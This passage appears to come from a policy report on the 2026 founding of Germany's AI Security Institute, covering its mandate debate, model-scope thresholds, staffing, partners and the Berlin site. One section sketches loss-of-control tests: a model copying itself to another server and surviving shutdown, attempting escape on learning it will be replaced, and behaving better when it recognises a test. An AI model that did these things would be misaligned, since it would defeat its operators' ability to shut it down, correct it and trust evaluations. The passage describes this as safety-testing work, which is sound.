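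The short summary lists the three tasks already mentioned for the institute: analysing models, working with institutes abroad and developing common standards. osna.fm's *Germany Establishes AI Security Institute to Analyze Advanced Models* adds that the Council had discussed the possible effects of advanced models on Germany's cybersecurity. The Council also discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws that secure essential supplies in a crisis.

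Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is to pool (*bündeln*) the capacities for analysing AI models. The verb implies that these capacities already exist. Although the headlines announced a new institute, the plan described there was to make better use of existing staff, which is also how the first phase began.

Cybersecurity is the only kind of risk in the published summary, which does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the effects of AI on society. Pralle and colleagues also write that the decision "seems" to refer mainly to cybersecurity. This focus fits the meeting, where the Council was discussing threats to the country two months after the announcement of Mythos. Cybercrime was also already a problem for the government. CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced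 models* notes that the Interior Ministry had counted about 334,000 cases in the previous year, around two thirds of them from abroad or from unknown places. That figure does not show how many of the attackers used AI.

By the next day, dpa had reported broader aims for the institute, which included AI safety as well as AI security, so that models "do not become dangerous for humanity". The safety aim goes well beyond flaws in operating systems. Kornelius may have shortened a longer text, or the ministries may have read more into the decision than it contained. It is hard to tell because the text is secret.

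### A virtual institute

The institute was to start as a virtual body at the BSI and the BNetzA and get a permanent site later, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026). Existing staff of the two agencies would take on tasks for the institute while keeping their employers. The interior and digital ministries, which were in charge, wanted to move quickly because AI was developing fast.

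A virtual start was also the easiest kind for the Council to order. As a cabinet committee, it can take final decisions unless the constitution or a federal law stands in the way, according to the Federal Chancellery's *The National Security Council*. The finance, interior and digital ministers are all members, so the ministries concerned had agreed at the highest level. The Council could therefore tell two ministries to combine what they had that same summer. But it could not give the institute a legal personality or its own budget that Monday evening, because in Germany a new independent federal authority needs a law and new money needs the Bundestag's approval.

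CADE pointed out that the government had announced neither a detailed structure and mandate nor a timetable. The published summary also leaves out how many people would work at the institute, which models they would examine, and whether anyone outside the government would see the results. The most striking omission, given the preceding two months, is how the institute would obtain a model that its developer had decided not to release.

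### Wildberger's explanation

On 9 June, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger called for world-leading experts. He gave Mythos as an example of what they should test quickly and named the British institute as the model to follow.

In April and May, British testers evaluated Claude Mythos, which the German government could not do. They had access to the model, a test built beforehand, and results from older models for comparison. They had been tracking the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and had made their tests harder as the models improved. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A new institute can hire good people and copy the published methods, but it would need several years to build a comparable series of measurements.

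The plan for the first phase also fits poorly with the British example. Britain had started with a new team for frontier models, whereas Germany planned to begin with officials from two existing agencies and find the world-leading experts at some later point. This might still work. The BSI's staff know German infrastructure, and waiting for a law would have left the country with nothing for months. But on 9 June Wildberger described the institute that the government hoped to have eventually, and it would not be ready to test the next model like Mythos that summer.

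### First reactions

The first reactions from industry were friendly. Susanne Dehmel, a member of the management of the digital association Bitkom, said on 9 June that Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France. This was generous, since Germany had only made a decision by then, while the British institute had been testing models for two and a half years. In its press release, Bitkom (2026) also asked for a research mandate separate from that of existing bodies, a focus on new systemic risks to Germany's security and sovereignty, and at least as much funding as the British institute has.

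The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, called the institute an important signal for Germany as a location for AI and wanted research and practice to be closely linked. Its members test and certify products for a living, so they have an interest in test methods they can use themselves. The association's wish could conflict with a national security institute's need to keep some of its methods secret. The newspaper MOZ reported on 14 June, in *Neues KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, that specialists were also pleased.

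A few people asked why Germany needed a new body when it already had the BSI. The question was an obvious one, since dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026) had reported on the evening of the decision that the BSI had carried out such tasks so far. PulseAugur's *Germany establishes independent AI Security Institute*, an automatic summary of a social media post, records one version of the criticism as "new institution, old structures". According to the post, the institute's success also depends on access to frontier models. This is thin evidence, and there is no sign of organised opposition in June, but the criticism still deserves an answer.

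The Mythos case appears to support the critics. The danger was to cybersecurity, which is the BSI's responsibility, and of the eight European authorities that Politico asked, only the BSI had got Anthropic to talk. If the government had drawn its lessons only from Mythos, it might have given the BSI more money, more machine-learning experts and the job of negotiating access.

The BSI's talks had not led to a test, whereas Britain had a specialised institute that could run one. But the British testers also had years of practice, an established relationship with the developers and a large budget, so the comparison doesn't show that having a separate institute made the difference. The BSI might have done just as well with the same advantages. Mythos added little to the older argument about risks outside cybersecurity.

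### The American block

By 16 June, the US government, which regarded Mythos as a potentially dangerous cyberweapon, had blocked access to Anthropic's models. When journalists asked Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt about the block that day, he said that the world was in an AI race and that it was good to be able to help shape new technology, because otherwise "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", as dpa's *Minister* (2026) reports. The US government had lifted the block by 1 July, according to ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026).

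The block came too late to influence the Council, but it showed a limit of the Council's decision. Until then, the obstacle had seemed to be a company that chose its own partners. A respected institute might persuade a company, but it is much less likely to persuade the American government. Dobrindt's answer was about taking part in AI development, and a testing institute does not give Germany its own frontier model.

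### Did Mythos cause the decision?

There is a good case that Claude Mythos prompted the decision. The Council made it two months after the model was announced, at a meeting on the effects of advanced models on cybersecurity, and the responsible minister mentioned Mythos the next day. Wählisch writes that the issue gained wider attention in Germany through the debate about attacks on the financial system using Mythos. As late as July 2025, the government did not mention any plan for an institute in its long answer to parliament.

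The idea of a German institute was older than Mythos. It went back to the Seoul text of 2024, KIRA's campaign and the researchers' proposal of October 2025, though the detailed plans came from outside the government. According to dpa, the BSI had also attended an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December, but that is a normal task for a cybersecurity authority. The ministries may have been working on an institute before April 2026 without telling anyone, which would not be unusual. However, the public evidence doesn't show a government plan that Mythos could have hastened.

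A month before the Council met, signatories to the KI Bundesverband's letter responded to Mythos and the British test by proposing a temporary task force, research money and new standards at the BSI. Mythos gave the government a reason to act on AI and cyberattacks, but the response did not have to be a permanent institute with international partners and a remit that also includes safety. The idea for such an institute came from the British example and from the people who had been recommending it for more than a year.

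Mythos probably explains why the government acted in June 2026 and why its first description of the institute focused so heavily on cybersecurity. The earlier campaign better explains why the government chose an institute. Germany might well have founded one eventually without Mythos, as other countries had, but the government had already gone two years without one, so there is little reason to think it would have acted that summer.

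## The dispute over the institute's mandate, summer 2026

The National Security Council's published decision did not settle which subjects the institute would study, and two different plans circulated over the summer. Wählisch contrasts a specialist laboratory for threats from frontier models with a public institution that examines how AI affects people across society. Bitkom wanted the laboratory, while seven researchers, three of them at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), had drafted a plan closer to the public institution. The government added its own proposal that the institute also assess what Germany could gain from AI.

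Nearly everyone agreed that the institute should advise and not regulate, so the dispute was about its subjects.

### Bitkom's laboratory

In Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from 2026, the institute's only job is research and situation reports on frontier models. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on four risks:

- offensive cyber capability, the ability to attack computer systems;
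- misuse of models to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- loss of control over the models themselves;
- mass manipulation, in which someone uses a model to influence very many people at once.

Bitkom introduces this list with "in particular", so a fifth risk could presumably be added. It is firmer about the exclusions, saying in its press release of 9 June that the institute should stay away from labour, consumer and data protection and from AI ethics because other bodies already deal with them competently.

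The institute would test current and upcoming models under controlled conditions, so that other testers could reproduce the results. It would send situation reports to the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the digital, interior and defence ministries to warn them early of dangerous developments, but it would not fend off actual attacks. Bitkom also wants it to develop ways of making models safer and to contribute to international standards, so "only research and situation reports" would cover a fairly wide range of work.

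The KI Bundesverband's case for an institute was narrower still, since it rested on AI-supported cyberattacks alone.

### The researchers' roof

The wider plan is called DAISI, for German AI Safety Institute. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* credits the plan to Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA (a German research centre for information security), Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute and Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg.

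Baum, who is on the executive board of the research centre CERTAIN, warned against building another centre in an already fragmented field. He wanted the institute to be "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, frontier developers, German industry, science, politics and authorities such as the BSI and the BNetzA. In his view, the guiding principle should be to enable the use of AI, not to slow it down.

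Wählisch writes that DFKI researchers want the institute's remit to extend to privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. Bitkom wants to keep most of these subjects out of the remit.

DAISI is probably also the broader design that Pralle and colleagues say a group of researchers proposed in October 2025. It fits their description and is older than the debate about Mythos, which brought it new attention. But the match is unconfirmed, because CERTAIN gives no date for the concept and Pralle and colleagues do not name the researchers in their discussion.

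CERTAIN also mentions that the BSI and the digital and interior ministries were already in talks when Germany was still one of the few major AI nations without an institute. So the ministries had apparently begun discussing the question before the Council decided it, though it is unclear how much of DAISI they considered.

Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, had called for an institute that follows the development of AI and its risks and continuously advises the federal government. His request, in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, was general enough that either plan would meet it.

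If hospitals started using a new general-purpose model to sort emergency patients by urgency, for example, Bitkom's institute would test whether criminals could use the model to break into the hospitals' networks. An institute with the researchers' remit could also test whether the model ranks some groups of patients too low, whether nurses notice its mistakes, and whether it reveals one patient's records to another.

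### Focus and credibility

Bitkom's case for a narrow remit rests mostly on talent, since it considers the technical level of the staff decisive for success and highly skilled people are scarce. A new institute that takes on eight subjects will probably do most of them badly. The study *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists specialisation and its trade-offs among the main challenges for such institutes, along with overlap with existing institutions and the relationship with industry. The British institute has more than 250 employees by Bitkom's count, yet even there the government removed bias from the remit in 2025, though probably as much for political reasons as for lack of capacity.

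This argument is weaker than it looks when it comes to staff, because an institute would not assign tests of hiring software to someone who can judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work. But the two projects would still compete for money, computing power and the leaders' attention.

The researchers' structure also provides a partial answer, because an umbrella organisation doesn't have to employ every expert itself. France's INESIA, for example, covers a broad range of AI systems by drawing on four existing bodies. But a developer that shares confidential material has to trust every participating organisation that sees it, which makes a single secure laboratory an easier partner.

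Bitkom's second argument is that such developers voluntarily give the British institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its competence, which is visible in its publications at leading conferences and in the journal *Science*. Bitkom therefore believes Germany should aim for excellent research in a small field. Pralle and colleagues add that uncertainty about the remit is itself harmful, since a developer wants to know whether its scientific partner might later move towards regulation. An institute that studied AI in recruitment would already be close to the BNetzA's enforcement work.

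However, the British example only partly supports this. Companies shared information with the British institute even while bias was among its priorities, and its reputation grew under a wider mandate than the one Bitkom now cites it to support. Developers seem to care mainly about whether the testers are good and can keep secrets. A broad remit makes both harder but not impossible.

### Resistance to political capture

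Bitkom calls its third argument "mission discipline". Bitkom argues that an institute that sticks to its core tasks can better resist politicians who want to use it for their own ends, and so protects its technical reputation. The argument has some merit, because whether a model can take over a company network can be checked, while people disagree, partly for political reasons, about what counts as fair treatment of job applicants. A new government would therefore have more to object to in the institute's work on fairness.

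But a narrow remit gives little protection against political use, as the American institute shows. The Trump administration assigned it a set of risks close to Bitkom's list, but also gave it the job of defending American companies against foreign regulation. Even when an institute covers few subjects, a government can use it by choosing whose models it tests and which results it publishes.

Wählisch would rather rely on stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. These would help under either plan and address the problem more directly than a list of excluded subjects would.

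### Harms that people already meet

The main argument for the wider plan is that it covers what is happening to people now. An applicant may lose a job, or a patient a place in the queue, because of a model's error. Many more people will deal with AI at work or in a public office than will ever be victims of an AI-designed weapon. An institute that has nothing to offer the larger group may find it hard to justify calling itself responsible for AI safety.

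Its opponents can reply that one successful attack on a power grid could do more damage than years of bad hiring software. They can also point out that Germany already has data protection authorities, labour courts and consumer associations to deal with such software, and that the BNetzA now enforces the AI Act. By contrast, hardly anyone in Germany was testing whether frontier models could help people make biological weapons.

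Bitkom doesn't adequately support its claim that others deal with these subjects competently, though. It gives no evidence in its press release, and in its position paper it says only that other bodies are responsible, which doesn't mean they can test a model. In the hospital example, a data protection authority can demand documents from the hospital. To find out why the underlying model misjudges some patients, it would need people who can design tests and the computing power to run them, which the institute is supposed to have.

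One compromise is for the institute to develop such tests and leave their use to the authorities, as INESIA does in France. This would cost less than a full programme on AI in society, but it would make the institute a supplier to the enforcers, which is what worries the developers. A government therefore has to weigh helping the enforcers against reassuring the developers.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Bitkom's more than 2,300 members include nearly all the global technology companies, and many of them sell or use the kinds of AI that the wider institute would examine. The researchers work at institutions that would fit naturally into the umbrella structure they propose. These interests are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but they do not make the arguments wrong.

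The narrow plan is more realistic for an institute that starts with staff from two agencies. But Bitkom's boundary is awkward because it defines what the institute covers by risk and what it excludes by field of law. Suppose a chatbot is very good at persuading lonely users to keep paying for a subscription. Bitkom would exclude this as consumer protection, but would include the same chatbot as mass manipulation if someone used it to change the users' votes. Testers would run almost the same experiment in both cases, comparing how much people change their minds with and without talking to the model, so it would make little sense to let them study only one.

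### Opportunities and resilience

The government had spoken of opportunities from the beginning. On 8 June it said that the institute would help assess "the opportunities and risks" of advanced models, according to dpa. Parliamentary State Secretary Thomas Jarzombek later indicated that the institute would grow to cover more subjects and have more capacity. According to Pralle and colleagues, the government announced at the end of August that the institute would evaluate opportunities as well as risks, strengthen Germany's resilience in AI, and pass security-relevant findings on to business and civil society.

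The Hertie School, a Berlin university for public policy, described the government's current plans in an event notice titled *An AI Safety and Prosperity Institute for Germany?*. According to the notice, the institute would have a dual mandate in the long run and be paired with a "Prosperity Institute", which would track the effects of AI on jobs, value creation and competitiveness. This is how the organisers understood the plans, and the government's published wording is vaguer.

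The organisers defend the combination by arguing that safety is a precondition for prosperity, because European companies often lack access to adequate defences against cyberattacks. Mythos, for example, can find flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders, and one test measures both the danger and the benefit. A waterworks deciding whether to let such a model search its systems needs to know what it might gain. If the institute reported only the risks, its advice would lean towards avoiding new models, which can be more dangerous than using them.

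Critics object that economic promotion could compromise the institute's assessment of risks. The industry association Bitkom wants other parts of the government to handle AI competitiveness and the expansion of data centres, and to consult the institute when they need technical expertise. Bitkom takes this position even though its members would be the first to benefit from a state body that promoted AI. Wählisch warns that without safeguards the institute could become an extension of industrial policy.

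This could happen without anyone falsifying a result. For example, a German company might use federal money to develop a model that controls factory machines, and the digital minister might be due to present it at a trade fair. If the institute's testers discovered two weeks before the fair that a simple trick made the model switch off a safety function, their superiors could ask for another round of tests that would last until after the fair, or publish the finding in the middle of a long report on productivity gains. Either step would be easy to justify, but the factories would learn of the problem too late. The BMDS promotes AI in Germany and is also one of the two ministries in charge of the institute, so the conflict of interest exists even without a mandate for opportunities.

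Whether "assessing opportunities" is compatible with honest risk assessment depends on what the phrase means. Measuring how much faster defenders find flaws with a model's help is compatible, because it is the same kind of work as a risk evaluation and the result may be disappointing. But if the institute has to show that AI is spreading through German industry, it has an interest in reporting good news. Bitkom is right that this task belongs elsewhere.

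"Resilience" is just as open to interpretation. According to the company website Fame Systems, the digital ministry warned when it announced the launch that very capable models could threaten the resilience of the economy, society and democracy. Resilience in this sense means being prepared, and the mention of democracy could even cover Bitkom's fourth risk, mass manipulation. But strengthening resilience involves practical work, such as helping hospitals and waterworks repair their systems, which the institute Bitkom proposes would leave to others.

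### Which models to test

An institute also has to decide which models to examine. It could use the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. To fall into this category, a model must be general-purpose, able to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and have capabilities on the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also add general-purpose models below the threshold.

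A common rule of thumb shows where the threshold lies. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (or weight) and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the threshold. Training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

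Any fixed limit has borderline cases. A bigger weakness is that the number of training operations doesn't measure what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models can stay below the limit. But developers can calculate the number before training starts, and an institute that used the AI Office's category could easily compare results with the Office.

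The genome language models that Pralle and colleagues want the institute to cover fall outside this category. By the same rule of thumb, training one with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion letters of DNA would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The model would also fail at the first step because it works only with genetic sequences, so the Commission could not add it to the category either. Yet it might help someone design a more dangerous virus, which falls well within the second of Bitkom's four risks, and an institute that used the AI Act's definition would not cover it.

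Pralle and colleagues also want the definition to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as well as proprietary ones. The AI Act's category already includes open-weight models that are capable enough, but a definition limited to the few best models of the day might leave most of them out. If a company publishes the weights of a model that is a year behind the best, criminals can run it on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the company can't monitor them or cut off their access. For a German hospital, this model may be a more immediate threat than a more capable one whose developer monitors its use. Open-weight models are also the easiest for a new institute to test, because the institute doesn't need anyone's permission.

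The Seoul Statement would set a different limit, since it refers to "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model like Mythos Preview while its developer was withholding it from the public.

At the other extreme, the institute could examine any model that might seriously harm people. It would miss very little, but it would also have to cover thousands of products, including software that ranks job applicants. The table compares three possible definitions.

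| Example | AI Act's systemic-risk category | Comparable danger to national security | Any serious harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | If it has a dangerous ability | Yes |
| General model, 9 × 10²⁴ operations | Only if the Commission adds it | If it has a dangerous ability | Yes |
| Genome model, 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations | No | If it helps to design pathogens | Yes |
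| Open-weight general model, a year behind the best | Depends mainly on its training | If it has a dangerous ability | Yes |
| Software that ranks job applicants | No | No | Yes |

The middle definition fits the institute's purpose best, but it is circular because the testers have to examine a model to find out whether they should examine it. They could address this by giving many models a short screening test and fully evaluating the few that score alarmingly high. Even screening genome models would require biologists, and neither the BSI nor the BNetzA is likely to have many.

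### The position in December 2026

By December 2026 the government had settled the outline of the institute's first phase. The institute covers both the security and the safety of advanced AI models, a wider remit than the cybersecurity focus of the June decision. Its work could therefore also include the risk of losing control of AI, which the digital ministry named as a concern at the launch.

The government had also announced a second phase with more subjects and capacity, and had committed to assessing opportunities as well as risks. This went against Bitkom's advice, but the government had not adopted the researchers' list of subjects either. Pralle and colleagues, who updated their analysis in October, still called the scope of the mandate the most consequential open question and considered its long-term boundaries not fully specified. The same month, the government told parliament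 that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff and funding.

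## The start in Berlin on 31 August 2026

AISI Deutschland began work without a photo call or a ceremony, the news agency dpa-AFX reported that day. Britain had launched its institute at an international summit, but the German government had little to present. Officials at the BSI and the BNetzA had been working on the project since early August at the latest, and they stayed with the same two agencies after the launch. The launch consisted mainly of announcements. The government named Berlin as the seat of the first phase, said expressly that the institute would not be a regulator, and said that a larger second phase would follow.

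### How the two agencies share the work

The BSI handles cybersecurity and the BNetzA covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin. Together they are examining leading AI models, above all for their cyber capabilities and increasingly for the risk that people lose control of them.

The BSI is well prepared for its half of the work, since it deals with attacks on computer systems every day. The BNetzA has a harder subject in loss of control, because testers have to find out whether a model could escape its operators' control and whether it would attempt to.

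To test the ability, they might put the model in a closed network and tell it to copy itself to another server, start the copy, and keep it running after the operators shut down the original. They can score this step by step, as they would a break-in, and the BSI's specialists would recognise most of the steps.

To test the inclination to escape, the testers give the model routine office work without telling it to escape, let it come across a message saying that a newer model will replace it that evening, and leave a way out open. They repeat the scene many times with different wording and count the escape attempts. If the model makes no attempt in 300 runs, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate in that scene is below 1 per cent (a rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of runs), but that is not very reassuring for a model that millions of people use. The model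 may also recognise the scene as a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Little in the BNetzA's previous work resembles this. The closest thing is probably its regulatory sandbox, where it helps companies identify an AI system's risks and work out how to correct them. But a company in the sandbox brings a product with a known purpose, so officials can list in advance what might go wrong. The BNetzA may have found people who can design experiments on frontier models, or it may rely on partners abroad at first.

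The two agencies also have to combine their results. A model that could escape but never tries, or that tries but always fails, is less worrying than one that could escape and does. If the BSI reported only on ability and the BNetzA only on inclination, each report would give the Chancellery only part of the assessment.

The digital and interior ministries are both responsible for the institute, and it is unclear who would settle a disagreement. A dispute over how alarming a model is might have to go up through both hierarchies. The institute also has no legal personality, so it can't employ anyone or sign an agreement with a developer itself. One of the agencies or ministries has to do that for it.

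### Staff and leadership

The launch announcement gave neither the number of posts at the institute nor its budget, and the two ministries had not answered a question about them by 1 September, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an article on the Fame Systems website. The reports of the launch do not name a director either.

A headcount would be hard to interpret for a virtual institute, because it might or might not include a BSI official who spends one day a week on AI models. It would still show whether the institute has about ten people or a hundred. Ten people could perhaps run existing tests on a few models a year, but they could hardly also develop new tests, write situation reports for the whole government and keep up with partners in several countries.

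### The tasks in the launch announcement

The published tasks go further than the three in the National Security Council's summary of June. The institute is to:

- evaluate capable AI models technically;
- analyse the effects of AI that bear on safety and security;
- advise the federal government on AI strategy;
- build up expertise in AI safety within Germany, and the capacity to cooperate with others on it.

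The official term for this mixture is "think and do tank". An ordinary think tank reads other people's research and writes recommendations, but this one is also meant to run tests. The government also calls the institute an "analytical and operational" centre of expertise. "Operational" most likely refers to the testing, since none of the listed tasks involves helping to fend off attacks, as the BSI does.

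The government also expects the institute to derive policy options from its evidence, not just report risks. Suppose its testers find that a new model writes convincing emails in the name of a company's managing director. They could report how many employees fell for the emails in an experiment. Policy options might include a public warning, a rule that banks call back before large transfers, or doing nothing because criminals could already write such emails well enough. To choose between these, the institute would need people who understand banking and public administration, and it would have to estimate what each option costs.

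Another aim is to strengthen Germany's "digital sovereignty". Testing foreign models doesn't make Germany less dependent on them, but it can help the government make better-informed decisions about when to rely on them. For example, a ministry that wants an AI system for its files could learn from the institute whether a model it can run on its own computers is good enough, or whether it has to accept a more capable one that runs on an American company's servers.

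The digital ministry justified the launch partly by citing recent publications on AI safety incidents and what it considered increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. The incidents may have included the British institute's accident in July, when agents under test acted on the live internet.

### Passing findings to business and civil society

Pralle and colleagues report that the government also promised to share security-relevant findings with business and civil society in a structured way. This is hard because the same finding can help both a defender and an attacker.

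If the institute discovered that a freely available model could find a serious flaw in a program that hundreds of town halls use to store residents' records, the manufacturer would need the exact details to repair it. The town halls would need to know which version to install and how urgently. The Chancellery would need an estimate of how many towns were exposed, and researchers would like to know how the testers got the model to find the flaw. Publishing everything at once would give criminals instructions for an attack, while telling only the government would leave the town halls exposed. The institute would therefore have to tell the manufacturer first, the town halls when the repair was ready, and the public some time afterwards.

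The BSI routinely issues warnings and security recommendations, and the institute can use the same channels. These suit findings about loss of control less well, because no one can patch a model's tendency to work around its instructions the way a manufacturer can patch a software flaw within days. The institute could only advise companies to limit what such a model may do, for instance by denying it access to payment systems or requiring a person to approve each deletion of data.

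It is also unclear whom the government means by civil society. Consumer groups and journalists would mostly want general findings in plain language, while independent AI researchers would want the methods and data to check those findings. Publishing the methods and data would do more for the institute's credibility, but developers could then use them to train their models to pass its tests.

### Foreign partners

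The government puts particular weight on cooperation with European and transatlantic partners. According to the digital ministry, technical exchange with France, the United Kingdom and the EU's AI Office was already under way at the launch. No American partner appears in the accounts of the announcement, although "transatlantic" would suggest one.

"Technical exchange" could mean anything from an occasional call to shared test code, which would help the most. The British institute already publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, which spares a newcomer months of programming. But the most sensitive test tasks stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers. The German institute needs its partners' trust to get access to those tasks.

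### What the ministers said

Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said that Germany needed an institute able to move as fast as the technology. Building on existing agencies allowed the core to start work within about two months of the Council's decision. It is less clear whether the institute can keep up with the developers. The British institute published its results on Claude Mythos within a month of the model's announcement. To match that pace, an institute with two agencies and two ministries would have very little time for internal coordination.

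Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt spoke about keeping AI controllable while Germany tries to keep pace with its progress. Heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) gives "KI muss kontrollierbar bleiben" ("AI must remain controllable") as the new institute's motto. The motto is slightly surprising for the minister in charge of the BSI, because control belongs to the BNetzA's half of the work. He may have meant control in a broader sense that includes protection against criminals.

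None of these reports quotes the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, although she had spoken publicly in April about the consequences of Mythos and her agency supplies half of the institute.

### The two-phase plan

In early August a spokesperson for the digital ministry described the build-up to a larger and broader institute as step-by-step and modular. The government could, for example, add a team of biologists once it has the money for one, even if it can't yet afford a large computing centre.

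Starting this way lets officials learn how to run evaluations now, and their mistakes will do less harm in a small provisional body than in a large permanent one. But provisional arrangements tend to last, and the two agencies can carry on as they are for years without a second phase. In July, according to Pralle and colleagues, the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

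### The contest for the site

In June the government had postponed deciding where the institute would go, and several states and cities campaigned over the summer to host it. Saarbrücken, the capital of the small state of Saarland on the French border, made the best-documented bid. The city has a university, the research centres DFKI and CISPA, two Max Planck institutes, and branch offices of the BSI and the BNetzA.

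Saarland's government and opposition both supported the bid. Minister-President Anke Rehlinger offered financial help, possibly including the institute's rent for a time, and several research institutions backed the bid in a letter. In August the opposition CDU group in the state parliament formally called for the institute to come to Saarbrücken. The group's chair, Stephan Toscani, called Saarland "the ideal location". The CDU is also the Chancellor's party, so Toscani could hope that the federal government would listen.

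The offer of rent probably mattered more as a gesture than as funding. If the institute had 150 employees with 20 square metres each, at €15 per square metre a month, the rent would be €540,000 a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the €75 million a year that Bitkom considers the long-term minimum. Secure rooms for classified work would cost more, but salaries and computing power would still account for most of the institute's costs.

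Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. The case for Bonn was practical, because the BSI and the BNetzA both have their headquarters there and most of the people involved could have stayed in their offices.

*Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026) says that a Politico newsletter on technology and AI, citing several sources, reported on 28 August that the institute would be based in Berlin. The government confirmed this on 31 August. The two ministries and the Chancellery all took part in the decision, and reports suggest they wanted the institute close to the government's own work.

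Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred the government to decide on the whole institute at once and purely on the merits, and that Saarland would try again in the second phase. On 3 September, Wählisch still described the cities as competitors, which by then was accurate only for the second phase.

### Is Berlin the right place?

Pralle and colleagues think Berlin is a good location for the institute, mainly because of its advisory work. Its staff will write regular assessments for several ministries, answer urgent questions when a risk changes at short notice, and perhaps discuss classified material. This is easier when the adviser and the minister are in the same city. They point out that the British institute is in London, and that the government gave similar reasons for moving the headquarters of the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin.

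These examples are less clear-cut than they look. Part of the BND's technical reconnaissance stayed in Pullach after the move, so the service separated some of its technical work from its advice to the government. The BSI has advised governments in Berlin from Bonn for more than 25 years. Distance evidently makes advice slower and more awkward but doesn't prevent it.

Being near the ministries matters much less for testing. The computers can be anywhere, and a tester who spends three weeks building an imitation company network has little need to meet a minister. The institute could therefore have an advisory office in Berlin and a laboratory in Saarbrücken, but this arrangement would suit an institute of several hundred people better than one of thirty. An adviser who has to explain a result to the Chancellery needs to know how the testers got it, including awkward details left out of the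 written report, and splitting a small institute between two cities would make those details easier to lose.

Pralle and colleagues mention Berlin's large AI industry, its DFKI branch and the appeal of a capital city as advantages for recruitment. Berlin is probably the easier choice for specialists from abroad. But many suitable researchers already live in Saarbrücken, including some who helped draft the DAISI plan for a national institute. A CISPA researcher might gladly spend two days a week testing models nearby but refuse to move a family across the country. How much this matters depends on whether the institute wants to hire mostly full-time staff or borrow people from research centres.

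The argument against Berlin rests mainly on the German tradition of spreading federal institutions across the country. The Constitutional Court is in Karlsruhe, the employment agency in Nuremberg and the environment agency in Dessau. In 1992, after reunification, a commission on federalism recommended that new federal bodies in principle go to the new states in the east. By that rule, Dresden would have had the best claim of the five rivals. Saarbrücken would have had to base its case on its own difficulties, and Saarland did present the institute as part of its transition from an old industrial region to a technology location.

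Spreading institutions across the country brings skilled jobs to regions that need them and prevents too much from being concentrated in the capital. Pralle and colleagues consider these aims legitimate but separate from the question of where the institute can work best, and they favour Berlin for the second phase as well. They are probably right if the institute mainly advises. A few dozen employees would also do very little for Saarland's economy, but the regional argument becomes stronger if the second phase brings hundreds of jobs and a computing centre.

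The government also has a good reason to leave the second site open for now. It has not decided how large the institute will become or what legal form it will take, and it can't sensibly choose a building before it knows how much space it needs. Waiting also helps politically, whether or not the government intended it. As long as the second phase has no site, Saarland and Bavaria have a reason to support the institute's expansion, and the government doesn't have to disappoint anyone permanently.

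### Activity since the launch

Little public information about the institute has appeared since August. *Building a German AI Security Institute* (AI & Data Summit and Quantum Summit, 2026) lists three speakers for a panel of the same name at a technology conference in Berlin on 23 September: Daniela Brönstrup, vice-president of the BNetzA; Luise Kranich, who heads the BSI's department for technology strategy and information technology; and Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director in the research unit of the British institute.

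The programme lists the two German speakers by their agency titles and mentions no post at AISI Deutschland. This fits a virtual institute, and the titles give some hint of how senior the officials who speak for it are. The organisers placed the panel in a series on complying with the AI Act, although the institute has no part in enforcing it. Even people at a specialist conference may therefore find it hard to distinguish the institute from the regulator that supplies half of it.

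It is unclear whether the institute had tested a particular model or published anything by December 2026. It may have been working even if it had published nothing, because its reports to the government may be confidential and the BSI might publish a technical finding under its own name. But outsiders can't judge the quality of tests they never see. They would learn more about the institute from a published evaluation of even one freely available model, with the method and limits of the test, than they did from its launch announcement.

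## Access to unreleased models and separation from regulators

AISI Deutschland can download and test an open-weight model without permission. But the most capable models run on their developers' servers, and only the developer decides who can use them before release. Without the developer's consent, an institute has to wait for the launch and then test the model with roughly the same access as any paying customer.

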